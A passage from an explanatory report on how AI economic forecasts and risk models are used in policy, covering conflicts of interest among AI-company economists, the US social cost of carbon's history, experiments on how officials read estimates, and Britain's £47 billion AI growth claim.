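But usage data has limits, which Mishkin had to explain to policymakers at a summit in India in February. A record of a worker's conversations with ChatGPT doesn't show whether the employer is about to replace that worker with an AI agent. To find that out, she said, a researcher would have to watch the employer redesign its workflow. That information belongs to the companies that buy AI, and a government may be better placed to collect it than an AI developer. Britain has begun to try, and more than thirty firms, including BT and Rolls-Royce, have agreed to share data with its new AI Economics Institute, according to the Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*. The institute also plans a working group with Anthropic,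 OpenAI and other AI developers, so it may get their data too.

### An economist who contradicts his chief executive

In his essay, McCrory also publicly disagreed with his boss, Dario Amodei, who had warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years. According to *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026), McCrory wrote that AI had not significantly affected the American labour market and that he did not expect it to raise unemployment noticeably over the next year.

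The two positions are closer than the headlines suggested. Amodei's five years run until 2030, so both men could turn out to be right. McCrory also reported that hiring of young people had weakened in the jobs most exposed to AI, and both men consider those workers the most vulnerable.

A company that lets its head of economics say this in public clearly allows some disagreement. But McCrory's finding is convenient for a business that sells AI to employers and faces lawmakers worried about jobs. A study that lost the company customers or gave legislators a reason to restrict it would be better evidence of independence. Jack Clark, who leads the institute, accepts that there will be such findings. He said in a podcast interview that technology companies had typically told only optimistic stories about their products and that this had not worked for social media, according to The Transcript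 Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*.

It is also hard to say which results an AI company would want. A drug company wants its drug to work, so readers know which way its research might be biased. An AI company benefits from forecasts of explosive growth when it is raising money from investors, but it may prefer forecasts of slow, manageable change when it talks to Congress about unemployment. Imas was already at Google when he and Moll published their case against double-digit growth. Someone could read the essay as proof of his independence, since it plays down his employer's product, or as reassurance that helps Google politically. Readers can't tell which reading is right from knowing who employs him, so they still have to judge the essay's argument.

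### The Federal Reserve's task force

The conflict of interest is more serious when an economist advises a public body. The Federal Reserve (2026) set up five task forces, each led by three outside advisers, to produce findings for the committee that sets American interest rates. Jones leads the one on productivity and jobs with Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in technology, and Asha Sharma, an executive at Microsoft. If they persuade the committee that AI will raise productivity quickly, it may worry less about inflation and keep rates lower, which would help companies that borrow to build data centres. (Faster growth can also push rates up, so the benefit isn't certain.)

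In August, six senators objected that all three leaders of the task force have direct financial ties to the AI industry (*Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs*, Office of Senator Warnock, 2026). At a hearing in July, Raphael Warnock had asked the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, whether the group would include anyone with a different view of AI, such as a representative of workers. Warsh replied that one member was an academic, meaning Jones. The senators answered that Jones was on leave at Anthropic.

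Warsh has a reasonable defence. He told reporters he had looked for the world's best experts, including people who might disagree with one another, so that each task force could have its own "family fight". Jones, Andreessen and Sharma may well disagree, since Jones's work on slow tasks suggests that the largest gains are decades away. Tiku also reports Anthropic's statement that Jones serves as an independent expert. But three people with a financial interest in AI can disagree about how fast it will spread without knowing much about what it is like for a clerk whose job is changing. The senators asked Warsh to widen the range of views by adding people who have no ties to the industry and can speak for workers, without asking him to remove anyone.

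Disclosure helped, because the Fed's announcement described Jones as "currently on leave at Anthropic", and senators were asking about the task force within a week. But the committee can't tell from disclosure how much to discount his advice, and Warsh omitted the important part from his answer at the hearing. The task forces should make their recommendations by the end of 2026, according to Harvard FAS.

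Britain handled a similar conflict differently. Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's AI plan, took a full-time job at Anthropic while chairing a public research agency. After members of Parliament criticised the potential conflict of interest, he announced he would give up the chair, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. The cases differ in that Clifford chaired a public body, while Jones only advises one.

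### Papers written before the move

Anthropic's salary can't explain the results of Jones's papers on extinction, because the papers came first. He presented the one-in-three figure in 2023 and published the article in 2024, and his slides from October 2025 already list the paper on safety spending. He is also unlikely to have sought these results to impress an AI company, since he has used them to argue for spending more on safety.

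Jones's new job may still change how readers see the old figure. On 25 June 2026, five days before he started work, the AI safety campaigner Andrea Miotti quoted his conclusion that a planner with log utility should accept a one-in-three chance of ending human existence. *Chad Jones, economist who'll be joining Anthropic* (Miotti, 2026) introduces the quotation with only the words of its title. The quotation is accurate and keeps the condition of log utility, but it leaves out the guess about the yearly danger. Next to the news of his job, a hypothetical result looks like the opinion of someone an AI company chose to hire.

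A campaigner for more safety spending can just as easily use Jones's new affiliation, by saying that an economist at Anthropic has calculated that the world spends far too little on preventing extinction. That sounds more impressive than the same claim from a Stanford professor because it seems to go against Anthropic's interest, but Jones made the calculation before he joined the company.

Jones's published equations also give readers some protection, because anyone can change γ or the yearly danger and recalculate the answer, whoever pays him. The same will be true of any model he publishes while at Anthropic, but readers won't know whether he built others that the company preferred to keep private. Claims that rest on a company's internal data are harder to check, because outsiders may be unable to repeat even the published calculation.

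## What happened when governments wrote a contested climate number into policy?

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the damage done by emitting one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. From 2008 until 2025, US agencies used it to help judge whether rules on cars, power stations and walk-in freezers were worth their cost. The estimate and the models of AI risk both depend on assumptions about a distant future, but only the estimate had to withstand public comment, outside review and lawsuits.

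A lawsuit helped prompt the US government to set a standard value for carbon dioxide emissions. In 2006 the Department of Transportation issued a fuel-economy rule that put no value on the emissions it would prevent. In 2008 a federal appeals court sent the rule back, accepting that estimates varied but holding that the value was "certainly not zero". Agencies then chose their own figures from academic papers, ranging from $0 to $159 a tonne, according to GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors. In 2009 the White House set up a working group of agencies to agree on one set of numbers.

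### From a tonne of gas to a sum of money

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the group's calculations and later published a more advanced method of its own. EPA (2023) divides the work into four steps. Analysts first project population, income and emissions as far as 2300. They then use a climate model to calculate how much warmer each future year would be with some extra carbon dioxide. Third, they put a price on that warming by estimating its effects on harvests, deaths, flooded property and the like. Finally, they convert damage in future years into a value today, which is called discounting.

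Suppose the extra gas causes $1,000 of damage in 100 years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, that damage counts as about $52 today, because $52 invested at 3 per cent would grow to about $1,000 in a century. At 7 per cent it counts as about $1, and at 2 per cent as about $138. All three values are based on the same estimate of climate damage.

EPA sets the discount rate with a formula by the economist Frank Ramsey, which adds a planner's impatience to γ times the growth rate of consumption. With no impatience and growth of 2 per cent, raising γ from 1 to 1.5 raises the discount rate from 2 to 3 per cent and cuts the damage from $138 to $52. The same γ determines Jones's results on extinction. In the climate calculation, a higher γ makes the planner spend less on prevention, because the people who would benefit are expected to be richer.

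Analysts repeat the calculation many times with different inputs and average the results. The working group had 150,000 results for each discount rate. EPA's newer method also averages three ways of pricing the damage and rounds the answer to two significant figures, fewer than much of the arithmetic on AI uses. But the models leave out most damage from extreme weather, and the chance that warming passes a threshold and causes sudden, much larger harm. EPA acknowledges that anything the models omit counts as zero, so it considers its estimate probably too low.

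### From $42 to $190, and then to nothing

These are the main official figures for a tonne emitted in 2020:

| Period | Value of one tonne | Discount rate | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, by January 2017 | $42 | 3% | |
| Trump, first term | $7 | 3% | Only damage inside the United States counted |
| Biden, February 2021 | $51 | 3% | Worldwide damage counted again, plus inflation |
| Biden, late 2023 | $190 | 2% | Lower discount rate, newer models |
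| Trump, 2025 | None | | Agencies told not to put a price on emissions |

The first fall had little to do with climate science. GAO compared the old and new figures using the same year's prices and the same 3 per cent discount rate, and found a drop from $50 to $7, solely because EPA had stopped counting harm to other countries. EPA also began using a 7 per cent rate, which lowered the figure to $1 in a 2019 rule on power plants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025).

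There is a serious argument about whether to count climate damage in other countries. In 2003 the White House told agencies to focus on domestic effects, and a government might reasonably put its own citizens first. Supporters of a worldwide figure reply that damage abroad affects Americans through trade and migration. They also argue that other countries may cut their emissions if the United States does, which would benefit Americans, though opponents doubt that those countries would fully reciprocate.

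The $51 that President Biden's administration adopted was the Obama-era figure, which the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases' *Technical Support Document* (2021) adjusted for about 23 per cent inflation since 2007.

The jump from $51 to $190 came from both a lower discount rate and a new method, and we can roughly separate their effects because both methods have a result at 2.5 per cent. Under the old method, lowering the rate from 3 to 2.5 per cent raises the value from $51 to $76. Switching to EPA's new method at 2.5 per cent raises it to $120, and lowering the rate again to 2 per cent raises it to $190. The lower rate therefore multiplied the figure by about 2.4 and the new method by about 1.6. Not all of the 1.6 comes from climate science, because the new method also lets the discount rate fall over time and accounts for risk aversion.

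EPA based the lower rate on evidence from market interest rates. In EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), the economist Maureen Cropper, an outside reviewer, called the new method a "huge advance." But someone who read only that the government had nearly quadrupled the cost of carbon might well have thought that scientists had found nearly four times as much damage.

On the first day of his second term, President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Unleashing American Energy* (2025), complained of "logical deficiencies" and "a poor basis in empirical science". In May Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025) that they would need to price emissions in "few to none" of their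 decisions. Even where a court required them to count the tonnes emitted, he wrote, they should not convert the total into dollars, because the uncertainties were "too great".

### Pindyck's complaint and Nordhaus's optimum

The MIT economist Robert Pindyck had already made a similar complaint in 2013, that models of this kind create a false impression of knowledge and precision. He argued that modellers can pick the discount rate and that their equations for the damage at high temperatures have almost no theory or data behind them. The models are also least useful for assessing the possibility of a catastrophe, which Pindyck thought was the main reason to worry. He still thought governments should act, and compared cutting emissions to buying insurance, which people do without knowing exactly how likely a fire is.

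The best-known target of such criticism is William Nordhaus of Yale, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2018. He built DICE, one of the three models behind the Obama-era figure. Around the time of the prize, the world would warm by about 3.5°C by 2100 under the "optimal" policy in DICE, although governments had agreed in Paris to keep warming well below 2°C. "Optimal" here means the path on which cutting one more tonne of emissions would cost exactly as much as the damage it prevents.

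That path depends on Nordhaus's damage equation, in which 3°C of warming costs the world about 2 per cent of its output and 6°C costs less than 9 per cent. Humans have never lived with 6°C of warming, so the second figure is an extrapolation from much smaller changes, and critics thought it absurdly low. Nordhaus and Lint Barrage later updated the model, and its optimal warming fell below 3°C while its social cost of carbon rose considerably. Revising a model in light of new work is good practice, but a government that had adopted 3.5°C as its goal would have been planning power stations and sea walls around a result that Nordhaus soon replaced.

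Nobody had to accept that optimum to use the official US figure. As GAO explains, the figure priced a tonne of emissions on the assumption that emissions would continue without new policies. It did not determine which policy to choose. This more limited use of a model is easier to defend.

### Leaving the number out

Clark's memo resembles Pindyck's argument in places. Clark warned that pricing emissions would "mislead the American public" by setting very uncertain sums against "more concrete costs and benefits", and listed discount rates and future economic growth among the uncertainties. But Clark also listed whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, which was not part of Pindyck's argument. Clark wanted agencies to do the least analysis the law allowed, rather than treat climate policy as insurance, as Pindyck did.

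The usual reply, which the appeals court gave in 2008, is that when an agency leaves climate damage out of a rule's costs and benefits, it in effect values that damage at zero. Zero is as exact as $51 and harder to defend, since hardly anyone who accepts that warming does harm would choose it as a best guess.

In February 2026, EPA repealed the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and the 2009 finding that these gases endanger the public. It estimated that households and businesses would be better off by as much as $1 trillion over 25 years. It left out the cost of the additional emissions, arguing that the uncertainty was larger than the small change in temperature. Joshua Linn and Kristen McCormack included that cost in Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* and found that repealing the standards for cars and other light vehicles alone would cost society at least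 $700 billion by 2050.

Climate damage is only part of the difference. EPA had also counted just the first two and a half years of fuel savings, on the grounds that drivers dislike the technology that saves the fuel. In November, Resources for the Future added about $780 billion for the extra air pollution from vehicles and power plants. Resources for the Future has some stake in the dispute, because its researchers developed parts of EPA's 2023 method.

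EPA applied its doubts about uncertainty unevenly. It still published a forecast of how much money repeal would save, although the savings depend on fuel prices decades ahead, and Linn and McCormack note that its price assumptions predate the Iran war. EPA claimed that its September repeal of most carbon limits on power plants would save $160 billion, according to GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency*. If uncertainty justifies leaving out one side of a cost-benefit analysis, it is hard to see why the other side should appear as a single total.

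The argument has since spread to better-measured harms. EPA issued a rule on power plant turbines without estimating the health benefits of less soot and smog, though an earlier version had put them at up to $670 million. According to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, the agency said its traditional approach had given the public "a false sense of precision". Critics of p(doom) make the same accusation, often fairly. But EPA could have addressed the problem by publishing a range, as Manski recommends, instead of omitting the estimate.

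### A dial that left marks

The published figure gave opponents something to attack, much as the railways in Porter's account could attack the Army Corps's interest rates. David Kreutzer of the Institute for Energy Research, who opposed the Biden estimates, argued during the 2021 public comment period that the models were mathematically sophisticated but "not robust enough" for regulation. Kreutzer also called the official document "almost more fiction than science." Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Lowered Cost of Climate Change, GAO Finds* reports that the law professor Richard Revesz, on the other side, expected GAO's account of the cut to $7 to weaken the first Trump administration's deregulation in court. A district court in Louisiana ruled against the Biden figures, according to ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves 'Social Cost of Carbon' Metric to Side Burner*, but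 the working group was still operating in late 2023.

Each administration could change the social cost of carbon, but even before any did, the official range was wide enough to support very different policies. EPA's *The Social Cost of Carbon* put the carbon savings from three sets of vehicle standards at anywhere from $78 billion to $1.2 trillion, depending on which of four approved values an analyst used. The working group told agencies to report all four, so the range was at least visible.

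Rules about method did less to keep the number stable than one might hope, because governments could change the rules too. The 2003 White House guidance set default discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent. The Biden administration rewrote it in 2023 to recommend 2 per cent for long-term effects, and President Trump's 2025 order restored the 2003 version. Each government could then say that it was following the guidance. But each change left a record of which assumption had moved, so GAO could trace the drop from $50 to $7 to a single decision. It could not have done so if a minister had simply announced that climate damage was less serious than people thought.

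Courts may soon have to consider whether agencies can leave out the number, though they could decide the pending cases on other grounds. Massachusetts, California and others are challenging the repeal of the endangerment finding, and a separate case challenges the power plant repeal. Both were pending on 19 November, according to Steven Jones (2026) in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*. In his memo, Clark maintains that no Supreme Court decision requires agencies to price emissions. He tells any agency that loses on this point in a lower court to ask the Justice Department about declining to follow the ruling in other cases.

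### Why AI risk would be harder

An official probability of AI extinction would have far less evidence behind it than the social cost of carbon. Scientists have measured emissions and temperatures for decades, and economists can study how hot years affect crops and death rates. When EPA updated its method, it could replace old evidence with new at every step. There is no such evidence for Jones's δ, and we would learn little about systems that don't exist yet from more years without a catastrophe.

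A regulator can estimate how many tonnes of carbon dioxide a fuel standard will save and multiply that by the price per tonne. Regulators can't do the same calculation for an AI law, because nobody has measured how much risk a given safety test removes.

The climate case most resembles AI risk where climate models are weakest, on sudden, irreversible catastrophes. EPA's models mostly omit these, though Pindyck thought they mattered most, and models of AI risk deal with little else. An official AI figure could therefore probably swing even further than the official value for a tonne of carbon dioxide, which went from $1 in a 2019 rule to $190 in 2023 despite all the evidence on the climate.

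Some governments avoid pricing the damage. GAO reports that France and Britain first set an emissions target, then value a tonne of emissions at the cost of the last cut needed to meet it. The disputed judgement is then a parliament's decision rather than part of an equation, and voters can see who made it. A legislature could likewise set a maximum acceptable risk from AI without using anyone's value for γ. But while officials can check a country's emissions against its target every year, they have no comparable way to check whether an AI company has kept the risk of extinction below 1 per cent.

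## How do officials read and use the results of economic models?

Officials are usually free to ignore an economic estimate or to quote it for their own reasons, though in 2008 a court in effect told American officials that they had to put some value on carbon emissions. Political scientists distinguish three uses of research. Officials may use a result to make a decision, as a ministry would if it refused to license any AI system whose estimated risk exceeded Jones's cutoff. Research may also change how they see a problem, so that an official who has never read Jones comes to think of extinction risk as something to accept in exchange for growth. The third use is symbolic, which means citing research to support a position one already holds, and most quoting of cost estimates in the disputes over AI laws is of this kind.

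Experiments are best at detecting whether a result changes what officials do, because researchers can show them the result and then watch how they act. Changes in how officials think are slower and harder to trace, and a symbolic citation can look just like a sincere one.

### Mayors who paid for evidence

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, 764 officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their town. The researchers then told each official the location and sample size of one real trial of such a programme. To learn the result, officials could give up some of their tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. They gave up tickets worth about $36 on average, and more if the trial was large. Officials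 who saw a result generally moved their guess towards it, though about a quarter didn't change theirs.

The second experiment measured what mayors did. At a national convention, researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute talk about trials in which reminder letters had persuaded more people to pay their taxes. About 38 per cent of those invited came. About 15 to 24 months later, 32 per cent of municipalities in the uninvited group were sending such letters, and attending the talk had raised the chance of doing so by 10 percentage points. The average effect across all invited mayors, including those who did not attend, was about 4 points.

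This is good evidence that research can change a decision. It is less clear that the numbers persuaded the mayors, because some may have learned only that such letters exist, or may have taken the talk as a recommendation from people they trusted. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. Reminder letters are also cheap, and several trials had tested them. An official who reads a forecast of AI's effect on growth has no trials to go by and may be making a far more expensive decision.

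### Good news and wide margins

Officials also have to judge how much a result should change their beliefs. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested this on 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers from governments, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. Participants imagined a programme, such as free school meals, in a place where 90 per cent of children were enrolled in school, and gave probabilities for its possible effects on enrolment. They then saw two made-up study results and gave their probabilities again. The study randomly varied whether the results were better or worse than the participant had expected, and whether they came with a narrow margin of error, a wide one or none.

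Vivalt and Coville compared the answers with the formula Karnofsky applied to charities, but used each person's own expectation as the starting estimate instead of zero. Suppose an official expects a gain of 2 points and a study finds 4. If the official's uncertainty and the study's error are equally large, the official should now expect 3. If the error is three times as large as the uncertainty, the official should expect 2.2.

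Good news roughly doubled the odds that a person would move their estimate more than halfway to the study's result. People also seemed to pay too little attention to the margin of error, but the evidence for this is weaker, and in two of the three main tests the effect could easily be due to chance. Vivalt and Coville then simulated how both habits would affect someone who read six studies of cash payments to poor families. That person would expect a gain of 4.5 points instead of 4.1. The range they thought 95 per cent likely to contain the truth would be 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2, so their overconfidence would be a bigger error than their optimism.

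Policymakers were initially more optimistic about the programmes than researchers were, and more confident in their views, although they said they knew less about the programmes. They were no more biased than the researchers in how they responded to new evidence. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that the Brazilian officials favoured good news, though their test was not very precise. So this bias may be common, but it hasn't been shown to be a particular weakness of politicians.

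People handled uncertainty better when they had to allocate money. In another part of the experiment, 308 participants saw results from real studies and divided a sum among cash payments, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. When the results for cash payments had wide margins of error, participants gave them 8.4 percentage points less and further research 5.7 points more. An official may therefore state a belief too confidently and still act with some caution.

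People also responded more sensibly to a study's precision when they saw its sample size than when they saw the equivalent margin of error. Adding the sample size would be an easy way to improve a report on school meals, but an estimate of extinction risk has no sample to report.

### "Likely", or 65 per cent

Many intelligence agencies avoid giving probabilities as numbers, for fear of false precision. Exact ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend", according to a 2007 US intelligence estimate, and in 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to express likelihood in percentages. For *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) recruited 407 national security officials, mostly military officers on advanced courses, to test whether numerical probabilities make decision-makers bolder.

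The first group, of 208 officials, read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. Some read estimates in words, such as a "likely" chance that the hostages were at the suspected site, while others read them as numbers, such as a 65 per cent chance. Everyone rated their support for going ahead on a seven-point scale. A second group, of 199, read only about the hostage rescue, with the chance given as either "likely" or 65 per cent. Average support in this group was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, and officials who saw numbers were also keener to wait for more information.

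The finding is evidence against the idea that numbers embolden people, but among officials it comes mostly from that one story. In the first group, numbers lowered support for the same version of the rescue by 0.92 points. Across all the scenarios, the drop was only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. The drop was more consistent among members of the public, averaging 0.45 points. One possible reason for the caution is that some people take "likely" to mean much more than 65 per cent, so the vague word makes them bolder than the number does.

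Numbers affected the people producing them differently. Friedman and colleagues also asked the first group for their own probabilities on 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials who had to answer in percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from seven phrases, and the increase was largest among those worst at the task. An agency that asks its staff for percentages may therefore get overconfident estimates, even if the minister who reads them becomes more careful.

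Officials tend to be far too certain of their judgements. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected more than 60,000 judgements from 1,894 officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true 58 per cent of the time, and 96 per cent of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain throughout. The bias was similar whether they answered in words or numbers. They were also especially prone to accept false statements as true. This suggests an official might give a higher probability of an AI catastrophe when asked how likely it is to happen than when asked how likely it is to be avoided.

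These were quick survey answers, and an institution can do better than its members' first impressions. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts made on the job, and those forecasts were too cautious. Training may also help, since a two-minute session noticeably reduced overconfidence in his own experiment.

### The source of Britain's £47 billion

On 13 January 2025 the British government accepted all 50 recommendations in Matt Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Its announcement, *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year if Britain fully embraced it, and added that these gains could be worth up to an average of £47 billion a year over a decade.

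The 1.5 per cent figure comes from a two-page box by the economist Marina Tavares in the IMF's *Slowdown in Global Medium-Term Growth* (2024). She used a model in which AI takes over some tasks and makes people better at others. In the first scenario, AI mainly helps people whose jobs it complements, and British output eventually rises by almost 10 per cent. In the second, AI also raises productivity more widely, and output rises by 16 per cent. Tavares expected most of the gain within ten years and estimated that productivity would grow by 0.9 to 1.5 per cent a year. Those rates compound to 9.4 and 16 per cent over a decade, so the yearly figures appear to be the two long-run totals spread over ten years.

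Several things that a reader would need in order to judge the 1.5 did not reach the government's announcement:

- It was the higher of two scenarios, and the lower one gave 0.9.
- The model compared the economy before AI with the economy after it had fully adjusted, which is different from forecasting each year on the way.
- Most of the 16 per cent came from investment in more equipment and software. Total factor productivity rose by less than 4 per cent.
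- Incomes rose by 2 per cent for low earners and almost 14 per cent for high earners, so inequality increased.
- About 60 per cent of jobs in rich countries were exposed to AI, and in half of those it might reduce the demand for workers.

The announcement was worded cautiously, with "if", "as much as", "if fully realised" and "up to" all appearing within two sentences. But readers couldn't tell from these phrases whether the low estimate was 1.4 or 0.1, and "0.9 to 1.5" would have taken less space. Nine months earlier, Bloomberg Law's *IMF Expects UK Economy to Be Big Growth Winner From AI Boom* (2024) had given both ends of the range.

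An outsider would also have had trouble checking the model in January 2025. Tavares referred readers to an unpublished paper for the details, and *AI Adoption and Inequality*, a working paper by the same three economists (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), did not appear until April. It was mainly about who gains and who loses, which the announcement had left out. The IMF had published some of the results on inequality in an earlier note, so ministers could have known about them.

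### What the sum of money measures

The IMF box contains no figure in pounds. The government gave the £47 billion without showing the calculation beside it, and there is more than one way to turn 1.5 per cent a year into money. British output was roughly £2.8 trillion a year at the time. If we hold it there and add only the effect of AI, the IMF's two rates give these sums:

| What the sum describes | At 0.9% a year | At 1.5% a year |
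|---|---|---|
| Output added in a single year | £25 billion | £42 billion |
| Average yearly gain over ten years | £140 billion | £240 billion |
| Yearly gain by the tenth year | £260 billion | £450 billion |

The £47 billion is close to the £42 billion in the first row, and would match it if the economy also grew as usual over the decade. So it seems to be the amount AI adds each year on top of what it had already added. But most people would take "an average £47 billion" a year to mean the whole gain, which is in the second row. On that reading, the government understated the IMF's higher scenario by a factor of about five. If ministers had wanted only to impress, they would have used the figure in the last row.

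A reader who takes the £47 billion as the whole gain would conclude that AI might make Britain about 1.7 per cent richer, which happens to be much nearer to Acemoglu's estimate of roughly 1 per cent for the United States than to the IMF's 16 per cent. The announcement overstated the IMF's result by omitting the lower scenario, and probably also understated it through unclear wording. Someone who checked only that the IMF had published the figure of 1.5 would notice neither problem.

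### From an estimate to a reason

The government was using the figure before the plan existed. When it announced that it would commission the plan, it wrote that the impact "hinges on the wider development and adoption of AI" and could be gradual, wording that the OECD's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* preserves. It then put the gain at up to 1.5 per cent a year, according to ITPro's *UK government launches AI ‘action plan’ to drive national adoption*. The minister responsible told UK Parliament (2025) that he commissioned Clifford in July 2024. The 1.5 per cent figure therefore can't measure what Clifford's 50 recommendations would achieve, because they had not been written yet.

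Tech Monitor reported that the prime minister would claim the UK government's AI plan itself could deliver up to £47 billion a year. Intelligent Data Centres' *UK Government unveils £47bn AI investment plan* presented this possible gain in output as planned investment, but the investment that companies had promised in the announcement was £14 billion.

Outside government, the Tony Blair Institute's *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State* also used the upper figure when arguing that Britain needed a new source of growth. It kept one caveat that ministers later dropped: the timing of the gains was highly uncertain.

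In July 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked what assessment the government had made of AI's effect on economic growth. The Treasury minister Lord Livermore answered with the IMF's estimate of up to 1.5 percentage points a year, "if we embrace it fully and safely" (Parallel Parliament, *Business*, 2025). "Safely" was a new condition, and the IMF's box has no calculation of what unsafe adoption would cost. He also mentioned a review in which businesses had named AI as a source of growth, and said that was why the government was funding the plan.

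This looks like the second and third uses of research together. Ministers cited the IMF in support of a policy they had already chosen, and citing the figure also helped to define AI as a question of how quickly Britain could adopt it. There is no public sign that anyone compared a plan worth 0.9 points with one worth 1.5, or would have dropped the policy if the IMF had estimated half as much. A government could still reasonably want a new supercomputer and quicker planning decisions even if AI adds only a few tenths of a point to growth.

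A second official figure is easy to confuse with the first. When asked in September 2025 how AI might affect public spending, another minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited an estimate of £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That estimate was for fully digitising public services, which includes a great deal besides AI. He also described it as 4 to 7 per cent of public sector spending, giving a range for the percentage but not for the sum of money.

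### A range, and a list of conditions

The UK government has since published a better figure in its *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans*, which cites a 2025 estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could raise British productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. Officials put this at £55 billion to £140 billion by 2030. The top growth rate is lower than the IMF's, but the sum is about three times as large, apparently because it adds up several years of gains. Someone who compared only the sums would think the outlook had greatly improved.

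The IMF has also become more specific about what full adoption would require. In 2024 Tavares attributed Britain's large expected gains partly to its robust digital infrastructure, skilled workforce and regulatory framework. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026) makes the gains depend on infrastructure, financing, regulation, skills and openness to trade, and finds bottlenecks in all five. In its model, halving the constraints from regulation and training more people in AI would together raise the gain in output by two-thirds. That result is more useful to officials than "up to 1.5" because it compares policies. It still depends on the model, and on somebody deciding which regulations count as constraints and what those regulations protect.

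The Aqua Book, the British Treasury's guidance on analysis for government, is meant to stop officials from misusing models. The Treasury first issued it in 2015, after modelling errors helped to wreck the award of a rail franchise. Departments are supposed to have someone other than the analyst check the work, in proportion to what is at stake, and to explain to decision-makers how uncertain the results are. An official following the guidance would have wanted to know how the £47 billion was worked out and why the lower scenario was missing. But the guidance is for people who commission and produce analysis. A figure taken from the IMF can reach a press office without anyone in the department having run a model, and the IMF's reputation may make a check seem unnecessary.

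Parliament can also ask how an estimate was calculated. In April 2025 the minister for AI and digital government wrote to a Commons committee about the method behind the £45 billion figure, and the committee published the letter (UK Parliament, *Correspondence from Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government*, 2025). Five months later, Narayan was still giving Parliament the single sum. Publishing a method lets others criticise it, but doesn't oblige a minister to repeat the caveats.

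### If the model were about extinction

None of these experiments showed officials a model of extinction risk, or any forecast about AI. The hostage rescue is the closest comparison, since it involved a grave decision and a probability that rested on judgement. If the result carries over, an official who reads that an AI system has a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe might be slower to approve it than one who reads that catastrophe is "unlikely". But Friedman's officers were reading about the location of hostages, which intelligence analysts could investigate. They may also have known from experience how much to trust such analysts, and nobody has that experience with forecasts of extinction.

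A busy official could also mistake a cutoff, which is an unfamiliar kind of number, for an estimate of the danger. Jones's 4.9 per cent is the highest risk that his planner would accept under certain assumptions, but the official might conclude from it that an economist had found AI to be 95 per cent safe. Vivalt and Coville's results suggest that the promise of 10 per cent growth might move officials more than an equally well-supported warning, because it is good news. Applying their results to AI is a guess, since their participants were judging school enrolment.

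Researchers could test this fairly cheaply. The military colleges in Friedman's larger study gave his surveys to officials as part of their courses, and in most classes more than 90 per cent took part. In a similar survey, researchers could show some officials only Jones's cutoff and others the full table for different values of γ, then ask both groups what the number means and whether they would license the system.
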